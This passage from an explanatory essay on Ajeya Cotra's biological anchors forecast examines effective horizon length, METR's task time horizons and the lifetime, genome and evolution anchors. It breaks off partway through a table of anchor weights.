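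The effect on Cotra's estimate depends on whether the parameter count (*P*) or the computation per subjective second (*F*) stays fixed. If a transformative model needs 300 trillion parameters and uses as small a share of them per token as DeepSeekMath-V2 does, each token takes about 18 times less computation and training compute falls by the same factor. But Cotra fixed *F* and calculated *P* from it. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, a model that uses one parameter in 18 on each pass would have 18 times as many parameters, and the formula would then require 18 times as much data. Cotra's method would thus raise the compute estimate for a design that saves developers money, the same oddity that nostalgebraist noticed with Chinchilla.

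All of these measurements come from language models, and other kinds of training may follow different laws. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by a researcher at Epoch AI, collected exponents from several areas of machine learning and found that they often differed greatly. A commenter put the range at roughly 0.3 to 1.6 and calculated that the training estimate would vary by about 15 orders of magnitude across that range.

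That calculation applies the exponent to the whole parameter count. If researchers instead measure how much data a model of GPT-3's size needs and extrapolate from there, the exponent applies only to the remaining factor of 1,700 in size, and the same range of exponents changes the estimate by about four orders of magnitude. The Chinchilla correction was still smaller, at about one order of magnitude.

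The researcher thought many of the measured exponents were probably wrong, including some from 2020 experiments in which training was probably not optimal. Simple theoretical models support an exponent of 1, as does the Chinchilla study, the most careful large-scale measurement for language. The researcher therefore thought it more than 50% likely that data should grow in proportion to parameters. The researcher also thought *H* was harder to estimate.

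## What is an effective horizon length, and does training cost grow with it?

Cotra's full definition of the effective horizon length, *H*, is the average amount of experience a model must process before we can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to its parameters made it better or worse.

Predicting the next word of a text has a very short horizon. The text contains the right answer, so the model gets feedback on each guess after less than a second of reading time. If a model must instead run a project for a year, and the only feedback is whether the project succeeded, one example lasts about 30 million seconds. A single success might be luck, so the model may need several examples.

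Besides delay, Cotra listed other things that lengthen the horizon, including noisy feedback, outcomes that depend on chance, and situations that are rare but very important. A model that must handle an emergency that occurs once in a thousand hours has a long horizon even if it gets immediate feedback.

*H* was Cotra's biggest uncertainty, and each of her three neural network anchors covers one band of values:

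| Band | Subjective seconds | Everyday units | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Medium | 1,000 to 10⁶ | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours |
| Long | 10⁶ to 10⁹ | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year |

Within each band, every factor of ten is equally likely. The bottom of the short band is close to the shortest horizons of 2020 training, and the top of the long band is longer than our ancestors took to grow up and have children. Cotra's report gives the lower edge of the long band as 8.8 hours, which is probably a copying mistake. That figure is the median of the medium band, and it would make the long band's median about two months, not a year. It would also contradict her statement that all three bands span three orders of magnitude.

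### Seconds as a measure of data

One reader of the draft report found effective horizon length confusing because its units seemed to change. Cotra defines *H* as an amount of data, measures it in seconds, and then uses it in the training formula as seconds per example. The units are consistent because a subjective second is itself an amount of data. Converting text to subjective seconds is easy, but it's much less clear how many seconds of human experience a protein sequence corresponds to.

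The reader also asked why *H* in the formula should equal the amount of data needed to judge a small change. It helps to treat *H* as a multiplier, the number of times more experience a task takes to learn than one that gives feedback every second. The formula then can't be wrong about *H*, because any task that takes a lot of experience to learn has a long horizon by definition. But forecasting also requires that people can guess the multiplier in advance from how long the task takes to play out, and that could easily be false.

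### The case for long horizons

Cotra started from the observation that AI systems need much more practice than people do. Professional video game players train for a few years, while AlphaStar played 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft and OpenAI's Dota 2 system played 7,000. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, applies the same simple correction rule to every piece of data, whereas a person can think about what went wrong. Researchers had used this method for decades without making it much more data-efficient, and Cotra doubted that they could hand-write a learning algorithm as good as a person's.

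Yet she thought a single transformative model would have to learn about as efficiently as a person. A virtual worker has to pick up new skills on the job, and an automated scientist has to absorb ideas that nobody had thought of when its training ended. Her best guess was that researchers would achieve this through meta-learning, using the slow method to train a network that contains a faster way of learning.

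Evolution did something similar when it selected animals that were good at learning. Differences in learning ability affected selection only through animals' survival and reproduction, and a generation typically lasted several months or years. Cotra therefore took months or years as the "naive" default for *H*. This is separate from her evolution anchor, which assumes that training would take as much computation as evolution did.

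Such training might put many copies of a model into simulated worlds to compete and cooperate for several subjective years at a time. Or a model might spend subjective years on a theorem or a novel before a person judged the result. To finish in a reasonable time, the model would have to make thousands of forward passes per second, compared with at most ten for a model running at human speed.

### The case for short horizons

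Feedback on an action can arrive long before its consequences. Small children do their homework and brush their teeth because adults approve, though the benefits come years later. Similarly, people who know which steps tend to work can reward a model for each good step, or the model can imitate experts. Models may also be able to complete long tasks by chaining short reasoning steps.

What a model learns on short problems may carry over to long ones. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on arithmetic with small numbers would eventually learn the rules and could then handle numbers of any length. People do something like this too, since we plan for outcomes much more than a generation away.

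The part of a task with the longest horizon may also be the simplest to learn. Cotra imagined a simulated body with many complicated muscles that earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all takes a great many examples, but each can be short. Only a few examples need to last 10,000 steps, because "keep going left" is a simple rule. If one example in 10,000 is about direction and the rest last one step each, the average horizon is about two steps.

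She thought real training might work a bit like this. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system became very strong with a horizon of only about two minutes, largely because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

Cotra expected these methods to take years to develop, so she found a horizon of a few subjective minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. Her model doesn't include this change. She wrote that a more accurate version would make short horizons more likely over time, which would have moved the forecast earlier unless the model's general allowance for algorithmic progress already covered it.

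### Tasks with several horizons

Most real tasks combine skills with different horizons. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game, and strategy over the whole game. The effective horizon is an average, so it depends on how much of the training each skill requires.

Some of the people Cotra consulted thought that nearly all the training compute would go into predicting what comes next, and other skills would need very little extra training. Others thought that perhaps 1% or 10% of the data would have to teach skills that play out over months or years. Those long examples would then largely determine the average horizon. If 1% of the data has a horizon of one year, the average is at least about 3.7 days, even if the rest has instant feedback. Cotra leaned towards the second view at first but ended up very uncertain. She thought that differing intuitions on this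 question explained a good deal of the disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive.

She also sketched a model between the two. A fraction *q* of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. With ten timescales from one second to 10⁹ seconds, the last of which takes whatever is left over, the average is

*H* = Σ *q*(1 − *q*)ᵏ × 10ᵏ + (1 − *q*)⁹ × 10⁹, with *k* running from 0 to 8.

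- If *q* = 0.2, about 13% of the data is left for the longest timescale of 32 years. It contributes 134 million seconds and all the others together add 4 million, so *H* is about 4.4 years.
- If *q* = 0.8, only about one part in two million is left for the longest timescale. It contributes 512 seconds and the others add 409, so *H* is about 15 minutes.

In the second case, one two-millionth of the data still accounts for more than half of the average. At *q* = 0.9, every timescale contributes about a second and *H* falls to nine seconds. Raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.8 makes training 150,000 times cheaper, but Cotra had no measurement of *q*.

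### An experiment with handwritten digits

Jacob Hilton, who had worked out what Chinchilla meant for Cotra's forecast, also tested how the horizon affects the need for data. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained networks of many sizes by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The networks played simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy game based on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

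In the toy game, the network sees a random digit at each step, names it, and immediately gets a point if it's right. Because the rewards aren't delayed, the researchers lengthened the horizon artificially. They had the learning algorithm credit each reward to earlier guesses as well as the latest one, with the credit fading over a horizon of *h* steps, and varied *h* from 1 to 256. The earlier guesses had no effect on the reward, so crediting them only added noise.

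They then counted how many steps each network needed before it named 99% of the digits correctly. The number closely followed a straight line:

steps needed ≈ *a* + *b* × *h*

The fixed part, *a*, is the training the task would need even with perfect credit assignment, and *b* × *h* is the additional training needed to work out which actions deserve credit. Both parts depend on the size of the network and the target accuracy. Hilton and colleagues had predicted this linear relationship from theory. The variance of the training signal has one component that comes from the task and another that grows with *h*, and doubling the data can offset a doubling of the variance. The line fitted less well for short horizons and for the larger networks.

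So the data needed grows with the horizon, but at first less than proportionally. If *a* is 1,000 times *b*, lengthening the horizon from one step to 1,000 roughly doubles the data instead of multiplying it by 1,000. Far beyond 1,000 steps, data and compute grow in proportion to the horizon. They still grow with network size in the same way, so Cotra's exponent α wouldn't have to change. Hilton and colleagues didn't know whether the fixed part, *a*, is ever small enough to ignore in realistic tasks.

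This suggests that long tasks need less training than their duration implies, but the toy game leaves out some of what makes them hard. The network gets a reward for every correct digit, so it never has to try thousands of things before finding one that works. A year-long project judged only at the end has that problem as well as the problem of working out which actions led to the result.

The multiplier can be large. For compute-efficient training, a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits with a one-step horizon. Hilton and colleagues suspected that differences in how long rewards are delayed explain much of the variation between games, but they tested this only on the digits.

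### Can anyone estimate the horizon of a real task?

Balancing a pole on your hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it over months or years. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* uses this pair to show that, under the simple rule, learning to run a company could take up to eight orders of magnitude more compute than learning to balance a pole. Its author thought such estimates were probably too high. Someone learning to run a company probably gets much of the useful feedback long before the company succeeds or fails.

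Developers also start by training a language model on next-word prediction, which has the shortest possible horizon, rather than training on the long task from scratch. They then give it a smaller amount of training with slower feedback, such as ratings from people. The researcher suggested estimating the compute for each phase separately but hadn't tested the idea. Measuring *H* directly would take careful experiments at a scale that few organisations can afford. The researcher tentatively concluded that nobody could easily improve on Cotra's wide bands, but leaned towards the shorter ones.

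One reader of Cotra's report roughly estimated how much the short-horizon phase would save, using a scaling law measured on language models moving from ordinary text to code. For a task with a horizon ten million times longer than next-word prediction, the cheapest plan was to make the network about 1,200 times larger and train it mostly on the short task. Training would then cost 600,000 times as much as for a short-horizon model, instead of ten million times as much. That saves a factor of 16, which is small compared with the ten-million-fold gap. But the reader called the calculation "super bogus", since nobody knows whether the same law holds for other tasks or for much larger networks.

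### METR's task time horizon

The evaluation organisation METR uses a confusingly similar term, "task time horizon", for the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR co-authors put it at around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At the old pace, the horizon would have been about six hours.

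The task time horizon describes what a finished model can do, while the effective horizon length describes how much experience it takes to train one. In the digit game, all the networks reached 99% accuracy, so a test of ability would have rated them the same, but the ones with longer horizons needed more training data to get there. The task time horizon also isn't the time an AI spends on the task. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

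The effective horizon and the task time horizon may still be connected. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, traced the discussion of horizons back to Cotra, while noting that her definition differs from its own. It argued that models struggle with long tasks because companies train them mostly on tasks that are quick to grade. Practising a ten-hour video game a billion times, for example, takes ten billion hours. If so, long effective horizons keep task time horizons short.

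The growth since 2025 shows that this obstacle is smaller than the formula implies, at least for software. If training a model to do 27-hour tasks took examples that were each 27 hours long, Cotra's formula would require 1.7 trillion of them and about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, even for a network no larger than GPT-3. That would cost about $9 trillion at 2020 prices, and nearly $1 trillion on hardware ten times cheaper. No company has spent anywhere near that on a training run, so developers must have got most of the ability from shorter feedback or from a small share of long examples, as Cotra's arguments for short horizons allow.

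This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact 27 hours. Such estimates are imprecise: METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who had joined METR by then. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still gives a cost of almost $4 trillion.

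It's harder to learn about *H* from the speed of the trend, because developers were also using more compute, better algorithms and more reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. METR's November doubling time works out to the same tenfold a year, so growth hadn't yet slowed. If growth does slow at that point, that will be some evidence that longer tasks need more training compute.

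METR's tasks also favour short horizons, because a computer can usually check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Cotra's argument for long horizons is strongest in those cases, and METR found models weaker there. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

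## What do a human childhood, the genome and evolution say about the cost of training?

The neural network anchors depend heavily on the effective horizon length, which nobody has measured for a real job. Two of Cotra's other anchors don't use it. They add up the computation that went into producing a capable adult, counting either one childhood or the whole history of animals with neurons, and use the total as a guide to how much computation training would need. Her genome anchor keeps the training formula, including the horizon, but replaces the brain-sized parameter count with the amount of information in human DNA. Cotra spent less time on these three anchors and gave them a total of a quarter of the probability.

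### A childhood

Cotra assumed that an intelligent person takes about 32 years, or a billion seconds, to get from birth to peak productivity. With Carlsmith's figure for the brain, that gives

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is only ten times the compute DeepMind used for AlphaStar, and it would have cost about $10 million in 2020. Cotra didn't believe that $10 million could buy a transformative model, so she set the median for this anchor a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. For the neural network anchors she had allowed a factor of ten for the brain's better design, and she gave four reasons for a bigger allowance here.

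The most direct reason is that AI systems already needed far more experience than a person gets. Reading GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes of 32 years. AlphaStar and OpenAI's Dota 2 system practised for even longer. None of these systems was close to transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to expect larger ones to need less data.

Her next reason was that training compute grows much faster than network size, so a model ten times larger than the brain would take about a hundred times as much compute to train as a brain-sized one.

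She also used Christiano's comparison of machines with organs and organisms. Running a brain seemed to her like an organ's energy use, while raising a child to adulthood seemed more like manufacturing the organ. In Christiano's examples, human products were one to three orders of magnitude worse than nature on energy and three to five orders worse on manufacturing. This is the weakest of the four reasons, because the comparison doesn't measure FLOP either.

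Finally, evolution may give babies a head start in recognising faces, picking up grammar, seeing where one object stops and another begins, and expecting things to fall. Engineers would have to find a way to build the same knowledge into a model, or use extra computation so that the model could learn it.

Cotra called her choice of three orders of magnitude somewhat arbitrary, but a rough check supports it. If a model does ten times as much computation per subjective second as the brain and goes through 100 lifetimes of experience, as GPT-3 did, its training takes 1,000 times the computation of a childhood. Assuming this is the right anchor, she gave 10²⁷ a 50% chance of being enough computation and added a long tail of larger amounts.

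But the same check implies that the network learns from very little data. One hundred lifetimes is 10¹¹ subjective seconds, and Cotra's brain-sized network has 300 trillion parameters, so it would get one second of experience for every 3,000 parameters. Her own formula requires about two examples per parameter at that size. Even if each example lasted only one second, training would take about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times more than 10²⁷.

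Cotra saw two ways around this, and thought both unlikely. Researchers might find a way to train a brain-sized network on far less data than any existing trend suggested. Or a transformative model might turn out to be much smaller than the brain, with about 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second and a similar number of parameters, and learn from examples of one to ten seconds. She doubted the second because it would mean engineers had designed something much more efficient than natural selection had.

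The small model looks more plausible now than it did in 2020, because there is an existing model in this size range, DeepSeekMath-V2. DeepSeekMath-V2 isn't transformative, but a network of this size can evidently do difficult intellectual work.

Cotra's other main objection to the lifetime anchor was economic. If the anchor were right, there was a substantial chance that AlphaStar's budget, or a few hundred times that, would already have been enough to train a transformative model, and rich companies were not behaving as if that were so. It would also mean that the value AI adds to the economy could jump from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions within a very short time. This was a good argument in 2020, but companies have since spent the sums it was about.

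### Is a childhood a lower bound?

The unadjusted 10²⁴ FLOP is the smallest number in the framework, but it isn't a strict minimum for training. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain, and the bottom of his range, 10¹³, would give a childhood of only 10²² FLOP. A machine also need not learn as slowly as a child, who spends years of childhood asleep or learning to walk. Cotra wrote that with better algorithms the requirement might eventually fall below 10²³.

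The childhood estimate makes more sense as a lower bound on the computation needed to train a machine that learns no more efficiently than a person and starts with everything a baby inherits. Cotra thought the algorithms of 2020 fell well short of that, so she treated the estimate as too low.

Developers have since tested it by building models. They passed 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022, when Google's language model PaLM used about 2.5 times that much. Here is how some of the larger runs compare, in units of one childhood:

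| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Human childhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 10²³ | 0.1 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 64 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | nearly 1,000 |

The figures from PaLM to Grok 4 come from Epoch AI, which by mid-2025 had counted 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Many of its estimates are rough because, when a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which doesn't matter next to a factor of 20 or 500. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from the New York Times, which put the training of OpenAI's model at "nearly an octillion" calculations, according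 to Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*.

Not every leading model is this big. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the reinforcement learning after the main run, as backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply to that post points out that the largest Claude models may still have used more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI was getting better returns from the training that comes after next-word prediction. More compute hasn't always bought a clear lead, either. In 2025 xAI's Grok 4 had been pretrained on more data than any other model, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

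One childhood's worth of computation, about 10²⁴ FLOP, was not enough to produce transformative AI. Developers have been training models with more than that for over four years, and the world economy is not growing ten times faster than before.

The adjusted figure of 10²⁷ is harder to judge, because it describes what a model would need with 2020 algorithms. If the requirement halves every three years, the slow end of the pace Cotra assumed, it would have fallen to about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra both used more than that. About half of the probability in Cotra's original lifetime distribution lay at or below 10²⁷, so if the anchor was right, a run of this size had a roughly even chance of producing a transformative model. None has done so far, which should count against the anchor, but not heavily, because her definition gave researchers two to five years to get a run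 of a given size to work. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10²⁶ FLOP, came out only in February 2025.

The same runs are harder to reconcile with the higher anchors. A 27-hour task time horizon is a lot of ability for 10²⁷ FLOP or less. The short-horizon median is 10³¹ FLOP, and would still be about 2.5 × 10³⁰ after the same six years of algorithmic progress. But Cotra's test was economic, and going from long software tasks to a tenfold increase in growth may take several more orders of magnitude of compute.

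### The genome

The lifetime anchor leaves out what evolution did before a child is born. One way to measure that inheritance is by the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or two bits, so the whole sequence holds about 750 megabytes (7.5 × 10⁸ bytes).

The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, more than 100,000 for every byte of DNA, so genes can't specify the connections one at a time. They are more like a short recipe for growing a brain that then learns. Evolution searched the space of these recipes, which is much smaller than the space of all possible brains. Cotra asked how much compute training would take if engineers could search a space that small, using modern methods instead of natural selection. She kept the assumption that a model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and set the number of parameters equal to the number of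 bytes in the genome.

She again took the length of a generation as a guide to the horizon, and assumed between 1 and 32 subjective years. The middle of that range is about five and a half years, or 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds. With central values in the training formula:

- Examples: 1,700 × (7.5 × 10⁸)^0.8 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁰
- Experience: 2.1 × 10¹⁰ × 1.7 × 10⁸ ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ subjective seconds
- Training compute: 3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 10¹⁶ ≈ 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP

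Cotra's median is 3 × 10³³, about a tenth of this. The gaps for the neural network anchors are similar. Her median corresponds to about two examples per parameter, whereas the formula with these constants gives 29.

It isn't obvious what a network with 750 million parameters that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would look like. Cotra offered two interpretations, which would require very different things from researchers.

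Taken literally, the genome anchor requires a new architecture with about 400,000 times fewer parameters than Cotra's brain-sized network, each taking part in millions of operations per pass instead of 1 to 100. She was quite sceptical that anybody could design this in a few years. Ordinary networks are popular partly because their designers don't need to know how the brain works, and shrinking the parameter count this much would bring them much closer to writing the program by hand. If it were easy, researchers would already be doing it for games and language, since it would save so much training compute. Even with the right design, the standard training method might not be able to find good settings. It works by making small corrections, and a small change to a genome can have large and unpredictable effects on the brain that grows from it.

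She found it more plausible to use the genome only to estimate how many long examples an ordinary network needs. Engineers would train a network of 300 trillion parameters mostly on short tasks, and the genome would indicate how much there is to learn that takes years to show results. The arithmetic for this comes out neatly. A network that size needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples under Cotra's formula. If 2.1 × 10¹⁰ of them are long, that's about one in 30,000, and the average horizon is then

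1.7 × 10⁸ s ÷ 30,000 ≈ 5,700 s, or about 1.6 hours

This falls inside the medium-horizon band. On this interpretation, the genome anchor is a medium-horizon estimate in which biology determines what share of the training examples are long. The long examples still account for nearly all of the computation. If the others lasted a second each, they would add only about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Cotra had a test that made her doubt both versions. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so a mouse-sized learner should also need only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters' worth of long examples. She had already estimated that teaching an ordinary network to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does would cost about $200 million in 2020, too much for a research project. If the genome set the cost, it would be far lower. With one example per parameter, each an hour long, and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, training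 would take

7.5 × 10⁸ × 3,600 × 10¹¹ = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

That is $2.7 million at 2020 prices (the report gives $2.25 million). Several groups had tried to train networks that learn new skills quickly, but no model could yet learn something that takes a person several minutes to learn. Cotra considered this substantial evidence against the anchor.

But the test is weaker than its price makes it seem, because it uses only one example per parameter. With the 29 that her formula gives for a network this size, the cost rises to about $77 million. That's less than half of the $200 million for an ordinary network, but still more than anyone was likely to spend in 2020 on teaching a model to play unfamiliar games. If a cost of $200 million explains why nobody had done it, a cost of $77 million explains it nearly as well. Later runs cost much more, but they haven't settled the question, because developers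 spent the money on networks with hundreds of billions of parameters. Those runs don't show what a network with a genome's worth of parameters could do.

If mice and people have the same amount of DNA, the amount can't explain why people are better at learning. Presumably only some of the DNA concerns the brain, and some parts matter far more than others. Cotra noted that a more careful version would estimate the relevant fraction, but left the number at 7.5 × 10⁸ for simplicity.

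### Evolution

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that engineers would need as much computation as was done by the nervous systems of all the animals that led to us. Epoch AI describes evolution as a very large search over brain designs and environments that eventually found the human brain. The genome anchor assumes that engineers can use gradients to run a similar search much more efficiently, an advantage that is almost absent from the evolution anchor.

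- Time since the first neurons: about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds
- Animals alive at any moment: about 10²¹
- Computation per animal: about 10⁴ FLOP/s
- Total: 10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The population and the computation per animal are both based on nematodes, tiny roundworms that are among the most numerous animals on Earth. Estimates of their number range from 10²⁰ to 10²². The figure of 10⁴ FLOP/s comes from the best-studied species, *C. elegans*, which has about 7,500 synapses. Today's 7 billion people together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, who would have performed about a thousandth as much as today's population. Cotra took the average ancestor to be something like a worm because there were no people for most of the past 600 million years.

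Cotra hadn't investigated these numbers closely, and a separate estimate was higher. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) counted neurons instead of worms. It assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, and added a factor of ten for all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Of the neuron models in common use, the one that needs the least compute takes about 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Over a billion years, that comes to about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, or 3,000 times Cotra's total.

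Shulman and Bostrom's "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" gives a much wider range, because the compute needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. It estimates that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to simulate all of evolution in one year, or roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total. The inputs listed in the paper would put the low end about a thousand times higher, close to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which leaves Cotra's figure at the very bottom of the range.

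Evolution's estimated 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost about ten billion years of world output at 2020 prices. By this estimate, the GPT-6 Astra training run used about as much computation as 100 seconds of evolution. Cotra made the same comparison with AlphaStar, which used less computation than the worms perform in one second. AlphaStar was good at StarCraft, but if evolution were a good guide to how much computation training needs, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

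There is a strong case that 10⁴¹ is too high, because evolution was an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Population sizes depend on how much food and space there is, not on how many animals a search for intelligence requires. Whether an animal leaves descendants is also a very noisy measure of its intelligence, since a clever animal can still die by accident. An engineer could run smaller populations and test them directly on the abilities that matter.

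Shulman and Bostrom add that most natural selection was not for intelligence. Much of it went into contests between parasites and immune systems. Even where intelligence helped, its drawbacks often outweighed the benefits, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to grow, and an animal in a dangerous place may not live long enough to benefit. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always killed their carriers. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and that nobody had a good way to tell which. Saving 10 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's estimate down to the short-horizon median.

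Cotra knew about most of this and still left her median at 10⁴¹, though she gave the distribution a long tail towards smaller amounts. Lowering the median by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon median of 10³⁸, which seemed wrong for the anchor that assumes the least of engineers. Her estimate also left out the signalling between cells that existed before neurons, and the possibility that, for very simple animals, simulating what the DNA does might take far more computation than simulating the few neurons. She called leaving the median unchanged an easy fudge to make up for these omissions.

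The sum also leaves out the computation needed for an environment. Evolution tested animals in the real world, whereas an engineer has to simulate an environment or find some substitute. Shulman and Bostrom didn't think the environment had to be very realistic. If it did, simulating it could take more computation than running all the brains.

### What if we were lucky?

Shulman and Bostrom mainly addressed a more basic problem. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million. Then 10⁴¹ FLOP is enough for only one attempt, and an engineer who wanted to be reasonably sure of success would have to plan for about a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP. We can't rule this out just because intelligence evolved here, since anyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

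What we should conclude from our own existence depends on how to reason in such cases, which is disputed. On the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, such as evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether this was easy or nearly impossible, so you can't infer from this finding how easily intelligence evolves.

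The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. If a coin toss decides whether God creates ten people or a thousand, the fact that you exist should make you think a thousand is a hundred times likelier than ten. An easy path to intelligence would produce vastly more people in our position than a hard one, so this assumption all but rules out the hard one. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, where a hard path succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it multiplies the odds in favour of the easy path by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which no fossil evidence could outweigh. They recognised that some people would object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives even the slightest credence to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are.

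People who reject the self-indication assumption have to look in the evolutionary record for evidence that luck couldn't have distorted, such as traits that evolved more than once. Our existence guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that anything else did. The last ancestor we share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. So did crows and elephants, whose lines separated from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. Getting from simple nervous systems to brains like these therefore can't have been extraordinarily hard.

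This covers a good part of the period that Cotra counted, but not its beginning or end. All of these animals inherited the neuron from a common ancestor, and nervous systems may have needed a great deal of luck to evolve. The animals also share a planet, so a lucky feature of the Earth would have helped all of them. At the later end, no other animal has reached human-level intelligence, which may be because it's hard or because the first species to get there takes over the planet before a second can.

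The timing of evolution gives some evidence about the last part. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who each have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and looked only at those who succeed. For them, the hard locks all seem to have taken about the same time, whether a lock normally takes ten hours or a million years, and about that much time is also left over at the end. Life on Earth probably had about a billion years left when people appeared, so it can't have gone through very many steps that were each unlikely to happen at all. Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as ours did. Under the same model, at most one hard step very likely took place in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

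The lock example also shows that this evidence bounds the number of hard steps but gives little information about how hard any one of them was. Even a single step could in principle be unlikely enough to make Cotra's total far too low.

The step from ape to human, though, would have to succeed less than roughly once in 50,000 attempts to push the compute needed above the 10⁴¹ FLOP that Cotra had already allowed. Assuming at most 10 million individuals alive at a time, brains that run at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 6 million years (about 2 × 10¹⁴ seconds) since the split from chimpanzees, the total is at most 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. An engineer who already had something like an ape could therefore repeat this period of evolution 50,000 times before using 10⁴¹ FLOP.

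There is no similar bound on how much luck it took for the first neurons to evolve. That luck matters less if engineers can copy the neuron, and their mathematical models predict its behaviour quite well. Shulman and Bostrom still worried that these models might be missing something subtle that the first nervous systems got right by chance.

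## How are the rival anchors combined into one probability distribution?

The medians of Cotra's six anchors run from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Instead of choosing one, she gave each anchor a weight and averaged the distributions:

*p*(*R*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ(*R*)

*R* is the 2020 training requirement, *p*ᵢ is its distribution if anchor *i* is right, and *w*ᵢ is the anchor's weight. The weight is the probability that the smallest training run that works is about the size the anchor predicts, whether or not researchers train the model the way Cotra sketched.

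| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 35% |
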